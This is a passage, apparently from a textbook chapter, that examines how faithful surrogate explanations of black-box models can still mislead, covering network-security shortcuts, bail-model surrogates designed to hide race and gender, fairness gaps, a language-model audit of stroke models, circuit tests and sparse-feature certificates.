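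## Can a simple model match closely and still mislead?

A close match can mislead in three ways. The surrogate may match because the black box follows a bad rule, in which case the match is a reason to trust the black box less. The surrogate may leave out the thing that would have made people reject the black box. Or it may correctly describe a black box that has partly learned noise.

### When the black box follows a bad rule

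Suppose the best surrogate for the hospital's black box flags every patient whose nurse has already phoned a doctor. The surrogate could match the black box closely, and the black box could look accurate on past records, yet the black box would mostly give doctors warnings they already have. The surrogate would also fail on a ward where nurses don't record their calls, and so would the black box if the two still matched closely there.

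Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, looked for bad rules in published models that classify internet traffic or detect attacks on computer networks. Their software, Trustee, builds a decision tree that imitates the black box:

1. Train a tree on a random sample of cases, labelled with the black box's answers.
2. Find test cases on which the tree gives a different answer, and add them to the data with the black box's answers.
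3. Repeat these steps (50 times in the recommended settings), keep the tree with the highest fidelity, and cut it down to the few branches that handle the most cases.
4. Do all of this ten times and return the tree that agrees most often with the others.

A network specialist then reads the tree for signs that the black box has learned an accidental pattern in its data. For classifiers, Jacobs and colleagues measure both fidelity and accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. A perfect model scores 1.

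| Black box | Tree's fidelity | What the tree relied on | Black box on new or altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that detects VPN traffic | 1.00 | Three bytes near the start of each recording | F1 fell from 0.955 to 0.398 when the first 128 bytes changed |
| Random forest that detects 13 kinds of attack | 0.99 | For the Heartbleed attack, the size of the server's largest reply | Missed all 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks |
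| nPrintML, which also detects attacks | 0.99 | A counter that partly reveals the sender's operating system | Average F1 of 0.282 on a university's traffic, down from 0.999 |

A virtual private network (VPN) is an encrypted connection. The neural network read the first 784 bytes of each recorded session, and its developers had reported almost perfect accuracy. Trustee's tree had only three questions, each about a single byte, and matched the network on every test case. The first question was whether byte 49 was 17 or less.

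The recordings of ordinary traffic all began with an Ethernet header, which contains hardware addresses. About 90% of the VPN recordings had no such header, so the rest of their data started earlier. In these recordings, byte 49 was a code for the type of traffic, either 6 or 17. In the ordinary recordings, it was part of a hardware address and was nearly always above 17. The tree therefore separated the two kinds of traffic by their recording format, which has nothing to do with encryption.

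Jacobs and colleagues then changed the three bytes the tree used in the VPN recordings to look like those in ordinary ones. The tree's rule would now misclassify every VPN recording, but the network's F1 score stayed at 0.955. The network could use other shortcuts in the first 128 bytes, and its performance fell to about chance only when the researchers altered all of them. The tree had matched the network perfectly and led the researchers to a real fault, but the network did not need the three bytes in the tree's rule.

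The Heartbleed example is similar. In this attack, a short message tricks a server into sending back the contents of its memory. The tree's top rule classified any connection with a server reply above a certain size as a Heartbleed attack. When the researchers removed reply size from the data, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. This time was long because the program that generated the attacks never closed its connections between messages.

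The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks that did close the connection. The replies were about as large as before, so the tree's top rule should still have caught the attacks. Someone who had read only the tree would have expected the random forest to catch them too, but it missed every one. The researchers needed this new experiment to show how much the forest depended on timing.

nPrintML had learned how its dataset was made. The attacks came from outside the network and mostly from one operating system, while the normal traffic came from inside, and a counter in each packet reflected these differences. Removing the counter did not solve the problem. The researchers kept removing prominent features and retraining, and the model still scored 0.990 on the original dataset when it had only one optional field of the packet header left. On the university's traffic, it detected none of the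 1,344 denial-of-service attempts.

Large trees have to be pruned before people can read them, and pruning makes them match the black box somewhat less closely. For Kitsune, a system that detects unusual traffic, cutting the tree to three branches lowered its $R^2$ from 0.99 to 0.94. The pruned tree used only the number of packets that had arrived recently. That was enough in this dataset because the attack included a flood of packets at about six times the normal rate, but a quieter attack might go unnoticed.

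Jacobs and colleagues point out that one such shortcut is enough to show that a model can't be trusted, but a model in which none is found may still be untrustworthy. A very short tree may also mean only that the task is easy. They could study only models with public code and data, and they don't present these as typical of the field. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which classifiers of encrypted traffic recognise an app by its timestamps and fail when a device turns timestamps off. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) uses such explanations to improve models by identifying what new data to collect before retraining.

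### When the surrogate leaves out what matters

The specialists in these examples could object to the rule because they could see it in the tree. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) studied what happens when the objectionable part is hidden in the surrogate. Their black box predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The data covered about 32,000 defendants, and the model was right about 83% of the time.

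The researchers asked 47 law students which facts such a model should and should not use. The students most wanted it to exclude race and gender, and to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a black box that used race and gender and ignored the other two facts. The black box was actually a short list of readable rules, so they could also show it to some of the students and learn what they thought of the model itself.

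In the main experiment, 41 students each saw either the black box or one of three surrogates and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail and court history | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The black box itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
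| Surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All three surrogates matched the same model with nearly the same fidelity, yet trust ranged from 10% to 88%. The most faithful surrogate produced the least trust because it mentioned race and gender. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning apparently made little difference.

About ten students saw each version, which is too few to tell whether 88% is really higher than 70%, but the gap between 9% and 88% is far too large to be luck. The researchers designed the surrogates to mislead, so the experiment shows that a high-fidelity surrogate can deceive informed people. It does not measure how often this happens by accident.

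A surrogate can mislead even when it matches the black box perfectly. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two facts that always have the same value, one acceptable to use and one forbidden. If the black box uses the forbidden fact and the surrogate uses the acceptable one, the two models give the same answer in every case, so no test of agreement can tell them apart, however large the sample.

The match need not be perfect for the same thing to happen. Let $D$ be the disagreement rate between two models, $h$ the black box and $g$ its best readable surrogate. Let $h_+$ be the best imitation of $h$ that avoids the forbidden facts, and $g_+$ the best readable surrogate for $h_+$ that also avoids them. Then

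$$D(g_+,h) \le D(g,h) + 2\varepsilon_R + \varepsilon_A$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ is the disagreement rate between $h_+$ and $h$, and $\varepsilon_A$ is the extra disagreement with $h_+$ that comes from keeping the forbidden facts out of the surrogate. The proof uses the same inequality as the limit for an updated black box, twice:

- $D(g_+,h) \le D(g_+,h_+) + \varepsilon_R$.
- $g_+$ imitates $h_+$ at most $\varepsilon_A$ worse than $g$ does, and $g$ disagrees with $h_+$ at a rate of at most $D(g,h) + \varepsilon_R$.

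If $D(g,h)$ is 1% and both other terms are 0.5%, a surrogate that doesn't use the forbidden facts can have a fidelity of at least 97.5%. This works whenever the permitted facts together reveal the forbidden ones, as a postcode can reveal race. The same difficulty arose in the dispute over COMPAS, because models with and without race imitated its scores about equally well.

The surrogate gives the same answer as the black box for 98.2% of defendants, so its results are roughly as unfair, whatever facts it uses. The omission still matters because the students were judging the reasons, and a reader who sees only acceptable reasons has no prompt to check the results for different races. The remaining 1.8% also matters, since in a population of 32,000 it is nearly 600 people, who could all belong to one group.

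Asking better questions may help. When six other students could explore how the black box treated defendants of different races and genders, only one trusted it. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result is close to that for students who saw the model itself.

An explanation can also include the right fact without making its importance clear. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) trained models that predict loan repayment to be biased against either women or applicants from women's colleges. Explanations helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the college. In both cases, people who saw explanations agreed with the biased predictions more often. Telling people about the bias and which colleges were linked to gender helped them notice the indirect bias more often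 and make fairer decisions.

### When the surrogate fits some groups better than others

A surrogate can also fail to capture how the black box treats a particular group. A low overall disagreement rate allows a much higher rate in a small group, but doesn't imply one. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built surrogates for models trained on four datasets and compared fidelity between sexes or racial groups. The table shows how many percentage points the worst group's fidelity was below the average when the black box was a neural network.

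| What the network predicts | Groups | LIME | Additive surrogate | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | 5 racial groups | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Income above $50,000 | Men and women | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Death in intensive care | Men and women | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | 2 racial groups | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gaps were large for the bar exam and mostly small elsewhere. When the black box was a logistic regression, which is easier to imitate, no gap was above 3.7 points. Balagopalan and colleagues also tested whether the gaps were significantly above zero, but this adds little because the worst group can never be above the average, so even chance variation would produce a positive gap.

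The group with the lowest fidelity can be the majority. For the income network, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but the worse group was only 6.9 points below the average. The worse group must therefore make up about two-thirds of the people, which in this dataset means men.

Balagopalan and colleagues connect these gaps to a common measure of fairness, the difference between two groups' rates of a given answer. If $\bar h_1$ and $\bar h_0$ are the shares of each group that the black box flags, and $\bar g_1$ and $\bar g_0$ the shares that the surrogate flags, then

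$$(\bar g_1 - \bar g_0) - (\bar h_1 - \bar h_0) = (\bar g_1 - \bar h_1) - (\bar g_0 - \bar h_0)$$

The two sides contain the same four terms in a different order. The left side is the amount by which the surrogate misstates the black box's unfairness. The right side is the difference in how much the surrogate over-flags each group, so the surrogate shows the black box's unfairness correctly only if it over-flags or under-flags both groups by the same amount.

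A check for misleading differences between groups should compare the direction of the disagreements in each group as well as their rate. The hospital surrogate flagged 35 of the 500 men and 5 of the 500 women, while the black box flagged 20 of each. The two models disagreed on 15 men and 15 women, so the surrogate's fidelity was 97% for both sexes. But because the surrogate flagged too many men and too few women, it showed a difference of six percentage points between the sexes where the black box had none.

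Balagopalan and colleagues had limited success in closing the gaps. Giving more weight to points that LIME first got wrong narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets. For decision trees, including equal numbers from each group mostly did not help. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) suggests a reason. In artificial data, LIME's gaps were much larger when a group's test cases differed from its training cases, or when the link between inputs and outcome differed for that group, than when the group had fewer cases. More data from the same source would not correct either difference. For local surrogates, Burger recommends reporting the overall score and checking fidelity at the input to be explained and in any region that matters for the intended use.

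Nobody has shown how much harm these gaps do. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school officer who relies on a model and its explanations, and found that larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in how accurately the officer judged men and women. But they based the officer's behaviour on a study of a different task, and say the result needs testing with real users.

Similar differences occur with language models. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on five small models (up to about 355 million parameters). They compared the quality of explanations for sentences about men and about women, often pairs that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". Quality included how well an explanation reflected the model, how simple it was, and how much it changed when the input changed slightly.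 Of 5,040 comparisons, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference and 54.8% showed one above the researchers' threshold for a considerable effect.

That threshold was 0.2 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call a small effect. The 5,040 comparisons are also far from independent because they reuse the same sentences and models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained models from scratch on balanced pairs of sentences, so biased training data can't be the whole explanation. The differences were most common when the model's task was to identify gender and less common when gender mattered less to the answer.

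### When the model has learned noise

A surrogate can describe the black box's rule correctly and almost completely, and still mislead anyone who takes that rule for a fact about the world. The black box may have learned patterns that occurred by chance in its training data, and a faithful surrogate will reproduce them. Liu and Yang tested this in their audit of stroke models, using surrogates written by a language model, GPT-6 Astra.

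They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. Four types of model learned from 25 facts about each of the earlier patients: a logistic regression, an additive model, an ensemble of trees and a neural network. Each type predicted two outcomes, which made eight models. From each of these, Liu and Yang made three flawed copies, for a total of 32 models. Each flawed copy contained one of three planted errors:

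- **An underestimated group:** the model gave too low a risk to patients with a certain combination of characteristics, such as women with a particular type of stroke. The log-odds fell by 1, which lowers a risk of 50% to 27%.
- **A reversed effect:** a known risk factor, such as age, now lowered the predicted risk.
- **An implausible step:** the log-odds jumped up or down by 1 at an arbitrary point, such as a blood pressure of 159.

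GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, in separate sessions, using only queries. It was prompted to produce a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships, with no mention that anyone had planted errors. A program graded the answers using rules that Liu and Yang had set before the first audit.

The surrogates matched the models' log-odds on later patients with an average $R^2$ of 0.976. A simpler formula that an analyst would fit reached 0.959. Neural networks were the hardest to imitate, and the language model's surrogates averaged 0.941 on them. These averages include the 24 flawed models, so high fidelity did not show that a model was sound.

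The surrogates were also long, with a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the analyst's formula. Liu and Yang say people can test such a surrogate, but a clinician can't read it at a glance. A doctor can inspect a three-question rule in a minute, but would need far longer to inspect 128 terms, about 25 of which are products of two facts.

The language model found the planted error in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. Each model was audited three times with the same outcome each time, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. The three failures were all on one model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the language model listed the planted error first.

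A script that Liu and Yang wrote for comparison found all 24 errors using only queries, without a language model. They caution that the comparison is uneven because they wrote the script knowing which three kinds of error to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors, which the language model had to supply from its own knowledge. But the language model's prompt also named the three kinds of error, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would find a kind nobody had described. The planted errors were artificial and mostly large, which probably made them easier to find than many real faults.

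The language model also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of its reports to fail their preset check, which for steps and groups required an effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 655 failed, or 60%. Liu and Yang then looked at why:

| Reports that failed the check | Number | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Present in the model on average, but too small | 412 | 63% |
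| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 12% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 25% |

Nearly all of the small effects were steps in the two types of model that are built from steps. Their median size was 0.15, enough to change a risk of 20% to about 22.5%. The language model had mostly described something real but unimportant, and only 15% of all checkable reports described something the program could not find. Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results and set no minimum size for a "small" effect, so the table is weaker evidence than the 60% failure rate.

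The extra reports make the audit less useful when serious errors are rare. The language model listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of models with no planted error. Suppose that one in ten models in use has an error as serious as the planted ones. If the language model performed as it did here, 100 audits would find nine or ten of these errors and list them first, but about 79 audits of the other 90 models would also list a problem. Only about one in nine of the first-listed problems would be that serious. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check each report on the black box before a person reads it.

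A check on the black box can't show whether it is right about patients, so Liu and Yang took the unexpected relationships the language model had found in the eight models without planted errors and tested them on the outcomes of patients who joined the trial later. They counted a relationship as holding if it had the predicted direction and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

| Source of relationships | Held in later patients | Held, among those that also passed on the earlier patients |
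|---|---|---|
| Language model | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Search of the patient data by regression | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 35 of 348 (10%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| Random pairs of facts | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

About one in nine of the language model's relationships held, compared with one in seventeen random pairs. The regression search had a higher success rate, but its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. The last column gives a fairer comparison, and there the two are about equal. Counting each relationship once per outcome, Liu and Yang found that 19 of the language model's relationships passed both tests, and the regression search had also found 16 of those. Reading the black boxes therefore added three relationships that an ordinary analysis of the patient data had not found.

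The language model had also estimated the probability that each relationship would hold, but these estimates were a poor guide. Given one relationship that held and one that did not, it assigned the higher probability to the one that held about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment used one language model and one set of patients. The trial is also so well known that the language model may have learned some of its results in training, which could have raised the 11%.

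A relationship that fails the test may still be real, since a weak effect can have an interval that includes zero. The models' accuracy is better evidence that they had learned little of value beyond the established risk factors, because the more flexible models were no better than the logistic regression at ranking patients by risk. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the logistic regression assigned the higher risk to the one who died 79.4% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the ensemble of trees and 78.9% for the neural network.

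## How do these tests fare on large language models?

A three-question rule might imitate one yes-or-no decision of a large language model, but it can't imitate how the model writes text. Researchers who want a more understandable stand-in have three main options. They can run a circuit, a small part of the model's own network, with the rest switched off. They can keep the whole network but replace some of its activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next) with approximations built from a few features people can label. Or they can study a different language model, usually a small or open one, in place of a closed model they can only query.

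### Testing circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested six published circuits. It describes a transformer as a network of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward blocks, which process the information at each position. A circuit is a subset of the connections between these parts.

A circuit can't run alone because its parts need inputs from parts outside it. Researchers can set the missing inputs to zero or take them from a run on an altered text. In one task, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The researchers change 1973 to 1901, run the full model and record its activations, which no longer contain the information that the answer must be above 73. They then run the circuit on the original sentence and supply the recorded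 values wherever a connection is missing.

They tested each circuit for three properties:

- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score. The share of examples on which the circuit wins should be between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the rest of the network's score on an example should be unrelated to the full model's score.
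- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter. The test adds random paths to the circuit and measures how much the score changes when it removes one of the added connections. Removing a real connection should have a larger effect than removing 90% of these presumably useless ones.

Two of the circuits were in transformers that a compiler had built from short programs, so the researchers knew which parts carried out the computation. Other researchers had found the remaining four in trained transformers.

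| Circuit's task | Circuit scores higher | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence (hand-built) | Always tied | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Count a symbol's share of the text (hand-built) | Always tied | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continue a sequence that appeared earlier ("induction") | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Name the person who receives something | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
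| Give a later year | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Name the next variable in a program's documentation | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The caption of the published results table says a tick means the null hypothesis was rejected, but the text and the p-values show that it means the circuit passed. In all three tests, a circuit passes when the data do not reject the null hypothesis. The last entry is unclear because the main text calls this circuit minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections matter significantly more than random ones.

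The failures on equivalence are strong evidence, since shares of 3% to 24% are far below 40%. A pass would be weak evidence, because the test takes equivalence as its null hypothesis and counts a failure to reject it as a pass, which is the mistake equivalence tests were designed to avoid. With only ten examples, the test would reject equivalence only if the circuit or the model won at least nine. The circuit that wins 24% of the time would then pass about 73% of the time. If the null hypothesis were reversed, even a circuit that won exactly half of its examples would need roughly 75 examples to pass.

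The same caution applies to the induction circuit passing the independence test. The p-value was 0.67, but the dataset contained only 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

The equivalence test doesn't measure fidelity either. Like McNemar's test, it compares totals, so a circuit could pass by doing much better than the model on half of the examples and much worse on the other half. A perfect copy would never score higher than the model, so its share would be 0% and the formula, taken literally, would reject it. The researchers therefore could not run the test on the hand-built circuits, and counted them as equivalent because they match their models by design.

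A second set of tests compares each circuit with 100 random ones, and here the null hypothesis is, as it should be, that the circuit fails. To pass, a circuit must show that it matches the model more closely than at least 90% of random circuits would, which requires beating at least 96 of the 100. The circuits for recipients and later years passed even against random circuits with 90% of the full model's connections. The other two discovered circuits passed against random circuits with 30%. So the discovered circuits are not arbitrary pieces of the network, though they do not reproduce its performance.

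The circuits also contain unnecessary parts. The researchers could remove about half of the connections in the later-year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the recipient circuit, with little effect on how well each matched its model. Removing a circuit to see what breaks was a poor test of its quality. For these two tasks, replacing activations throughout the whole model with values from altered sentences did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activations.

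A more recent paper, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), questions the faithfulness scores that researchers use to find circuits. It describes pairs of equal-sized circuits in which the one with the better score reproduces the model's behaviour less well. In some cases, the worse circuit even scores better than the mechanism known to be correct. One reason is that a part of the network may receive different inputs inside a circuit than in the intact model, and therefore compute something different. Restoring certain signals from the intact model corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 persistent cases chosen by the researchers.

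### Rebuilding activations from sparse features

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activations hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a grammatical form. A decoder turns the chosen features back into activations, but never reproduces the originals exactly.

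In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) ask whether the rebuilt activations keep enough information for the model to predict text. They build a surrogate $g$ for the original model $f$ by replacing one layer's activations with the rebuilt version and leaving the later layers unchanged. The rebuilt version uses only the 64 strongest features at each position.

They measure both models by their loss, the average number of bits of surprise at each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. One extra bit of loss means the model gave the right token half as much probability. To stop one bad prediction from making the loss infinite, they average each model's probabilities with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. All losses then lie within a range of width $\Delta$, which is about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B.

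Their certificate, a guaranteed upper limit on the original model's expected loss $R(f)$, starts from the inequality

$$R(f) \le R(g_G) + \varepsilon + \Delta\eta$$

Its terms come from two steps:

1. On any text, the original model's loss is at most the surrogate's loss plus the gap between them. Averaging over texts gives $R(f) \le R(g) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average size of the gap.
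2. The researchers collect the features that appear in a separate sample of text into a pool $G$, and let $g_G$ be the surrogate restricted to that pool. The two surrogates $g$ and $g_G$ can differ only on texts that need a feature outside the pool. If such texts have probability $\eta$, the restriction changes the expected loss by at most $\Delta\eta$.

The same kind of argument limits how far two models' error rates can differ. The full certificate also allows for the error in estimating each term from a finite sample.

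Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call the certificate informative if it is below the loss of a uniform guess, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. The original model's measured loss is 5.29 bits. The table shows how the bound, without the allowances for sample size, varies with the layer they rebuild.

| Layer rebuilt | Surrogate's loss | Gap $\varepsilon$ | Uncovered features $\Delta\eta$ | Bound (bits) | Same top prediction as the model |
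|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.15 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 0.88 | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 0.34 | 12.52 | 36% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 7.17 | 67% |

Rebuilding layer 4, 8, 12 or 16 cannot give an informative certificate, however much text the researchers use. Layer 16 falls short only because of the term for features outside the pool, since its other two terms add up to 16.17. From layer 20 onwards, the certificate becomes informative with enough data. For layer 30 and 10,000 short sequences, it is 7.92 bits, including the allowances. Two smaller models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, also had informative certificates at the layers the researchers chose. The choice of layer made much less difference in GPT-2 Small.

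The pool matters most when the sample used to build it is small. With 0.28 million tokens, about a quarter of new sequences needed a feature outside the Llama pool, and the certificate was 12.05 bits. With eight times as many tokens, only 0.3% of new sequences did. The certificates also depend on the population. They stayed informative on text with 15% of its tokens replaced by random ones, but not on completely random text.

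Beating a uniform guess over a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is a low standard. The surrogates here almost always predict worse than the model, so the surrogate's loss is roughly the model's loss plus the gap. The bound then counts the gap twice:

$$R(g) + \varepsilon \approx R(f) + 2\varepsilon$$

For Llama-3-8B, this is below 16.97 whenever the gap is below about 5.8 bits. A surrogate could therefore typically give the right token a probability more than 50 times lower than the model does and still support an informative certificate. Even at layer 30, the best case in the table, the surrogate's most likely next token differs from the model's a third of the time.

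Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that if the goal is only to limit the model's loss, testing the model directly gives a tighter limit. For the same 10,000 sequences, a direct test gives 5.50 bits instead of 7.92. They build the certificate to learn about the sparse features, because it is informative only if rebuilding the activations does limited damage. The gap shows that damage more plainly. It averages 0.92 bits at layer 30, and Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of about 1.1 bits from the same sample.

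A small gap in loss does not mean that the features have the right labels or that the model uses them the way a reader would expect. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal leave both questions outside their framework. The average gap on ordinary text is also weak evidence about the gap on unusual text. The simplified transformers, for example, failed on new kinds of input. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found that rewording a sentence can replace most of its strongest features. They propose bounding the largest gap over a neighbourhood of similar inputs instead of measuring the average.

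A sparse-feature version of a model can match the model's outputs very closely even when the features that researchers trace in it have no detectable influence. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how models store and recall facts about a user across conversations in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate a feed-forward block's whole computation. For Qwen-3 0.6B, the version with transcoders gave the same top prediction as the original 98.7% of the time.

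The researchers then traced the ten most important features for each memory operation and switched them off. If the trace was right, this should have lowered the probability of the model's answer much more than switching off ten random features from the same layers.

| Operation | Extra effect of the traced features, 0.6B model (95% interval) | Extra effect, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Extract a fact from a conversation | 0.004 (−0.003 to 0.011) | 0.697 |
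| Decide whether to add, change or delete a memory | 0.259 (0.198 to 0.321) | 0.417 |
| Answer from a stored fact | 0.012 (−0.005 to 0.029) | 0.374 |

In the small model, the traced features for extracting and recalling facts had no detectable effect, despite the 98.7% match. The small model may spread these operations over more than ten features, or carry them out in its attention layers, which the method holds fixed. The transcoders could therefore still be right, but the result shows that each traced explanation needs its own test, however well the outputs match.

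### An open model in place of a closed one

Researchers can't trace circuits or fit sparse features in a model they can only query, so they may study an open model instead and hope that what they learn applies to the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Its main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage.

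For each question, they recorded the log-odds $\ell$ that a model gave to "yes" over "no". They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed, written $\Delta\ell$. For every pair of models they calculated two measures:

$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\ell_g,\ell_f), \qquad F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(\Delta\ell_g,\Delta\ell_f)$$

Here $r^2$ is the squared correlation, which ignores differences in scale, unlike $R^2$. $F_{\text{pred}}$ measures agreement on the answers, and $F_{\text{attr}}$ measures agreement on which sentences mattered.

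Median agreement across all pairs of models was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for which sentences mattered. Random variation in the models' answers doesn't explain the lower figure, because agreement between repeated runs of the same model was at least 0.91. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, agreement about what mattered fell to 0.17. They say the models often give the same answer for different reasons.

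The contrast is much weaker once the right answer is held fixed:

| Questions | Predictions | Which sentences mattered |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Right answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Right answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Right answer is yes, and both models are correct | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Right answer is no, and both models are correct | 0.20 | 0.51 |

An invented example shows why the first row is misleading. Suppose that two models both give log-odds of about 2 when the answer is yes and about −2 when it is no, with a standard deviation of 1 around each value, and that these variations are unrelated between the models. If half of the answers are yes, the correlation over all questions is still 4/5, because the variance between the two groups is 4 and the total variance is 5. So $r^2$ is 0.64, although the models have nothing in common except that both usually answer correctly.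 This is another form of the base-rate problem, in which an easy distinction accounts for most of the measured agreement. The difference between the two groups cancels out of $F_{\text{attr}}$, which compares each model's output on the same question with and without a sentence.

The last two rows have the opposite problem. They keep only the questions that both models answer correctly, which leaves a narrow range of log-odds and lowers both $r^2$ and $R^2$. Chlenski and colleagues present these rows only as a diagnostic. The middle rows are the fairest comparison. In them, the models agree moderately, and to about the same degree, on confidence and on which sentences mattered.

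Similar internal activity was a poor guide to whether two models relied on the same sentences. The open models attended to much the same parts of the text, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90, but one model's attention to a sentence barely predicted how much removing it would change another model's answer (0.002). Removing a sentence changed the models' final internal states by similar amounts (0.84), but the changes pointed towards "yes" or "no" to very different degrees (0.20).

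An open model can still explain a closed one in favourable cases. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence in a passage influenced GPT-4o most. On the third of questions where a single sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, Qwen named the right sentence 82% of the time. Random guessing would be right 29% of the time, and choosing sentences by the words they share with the question or passage would be right 63% of the time. On the other questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Keeping only the questions Qwen answered confidently did not improve its accuracy.

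These tests need the closed model's probabilities. The Claude and GPT-5 families do not reveal them, so the researchers had to leave both out.

### Screening a cheap stand-in

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach a more encouraging conclusion in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*. LIME and SHAP can need 1,000 queries for each explanation, so explaining GPT-4o's answers to just 50 questions could cost more than $100. To reduce the cost, they ran LIME or SHAP on a cheap model and used the result as an explanation of an expensive model's answers.

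They don't assume that this works. For each task, a statistical test first decides whether the cheap model is good enough:

1. Draw inputs on which both models give the same answer.
2. For each input, explain the cheap model and the expensive one. Measure how well each explanation predicts the expensive model's answers when parts of the input are removed. Call the results $q_{\text{cheap}}$ and $q_{\text{own}}$.
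3. Calculate $d = q_{\text{cheap}} - 0.9\,q_{\text{own}}$, and update a 95% confidence interval for its average after every input.
4. Accept the cheap model if the interval lies entirely above zero and reject it if the interval lies entirely below. Otherwise continue, up to 50 inputs, and reject the cheap model if the result is still undecided.

After a cheap model passes the test, the researchers use its explanation only for inputs on which it agrees with the expensive model. For other inputs, they explain the expensive model directly.

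This is an equivalence test that correctly takes a lack of equivalence as its null hypothesis and fixes the margin in advance. Its weakness is that the interval doesn't account for repeated checking. In practice, 98.9% of the cheap models that passed the screen met the 90% standard, averaged over two explanation methods and three tasks. That figure also depends on how many of the candidates met the standard before screening.

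Liu and colleagues report that the cheap explanations kept over 90% fidelity and reduced the cost of explaining GPT-4o by 90.5% on average. The 90% is relative to how well GPT-4o's own explanations do, so it means less on tasks where those are poor:

| Task | GPT-4o's own explanation | Explanation from Qwen 2.5-7B | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short reviews | 91.7% | 89.6% | 98% |
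| Exam questions | 88.0% | 80.8% | 92% |
| Sentiment of long film reviews | 78.4% | 70.9% | 90% |

The middle columns show how often each LIME explanation correctly predicted GPT-4o's answer to an altered input. An explanation that always predicted "no change" might also score well on this measure.

Liu and colleagues report over 90% fidelity, while Chlenski and colleagues found 0.45 agreement about sentences, partly because the studies included different cases. Liu and colleagues count only cheap models that pass the screen and inputs on which the two models agree, while Chlenski and colleagues include every pair of models and every question. Among questions that both models answered correctly, agreement about sentences was somewhat higher, at 0.51 to 0.56, which suggests that screening out disagreements helps.

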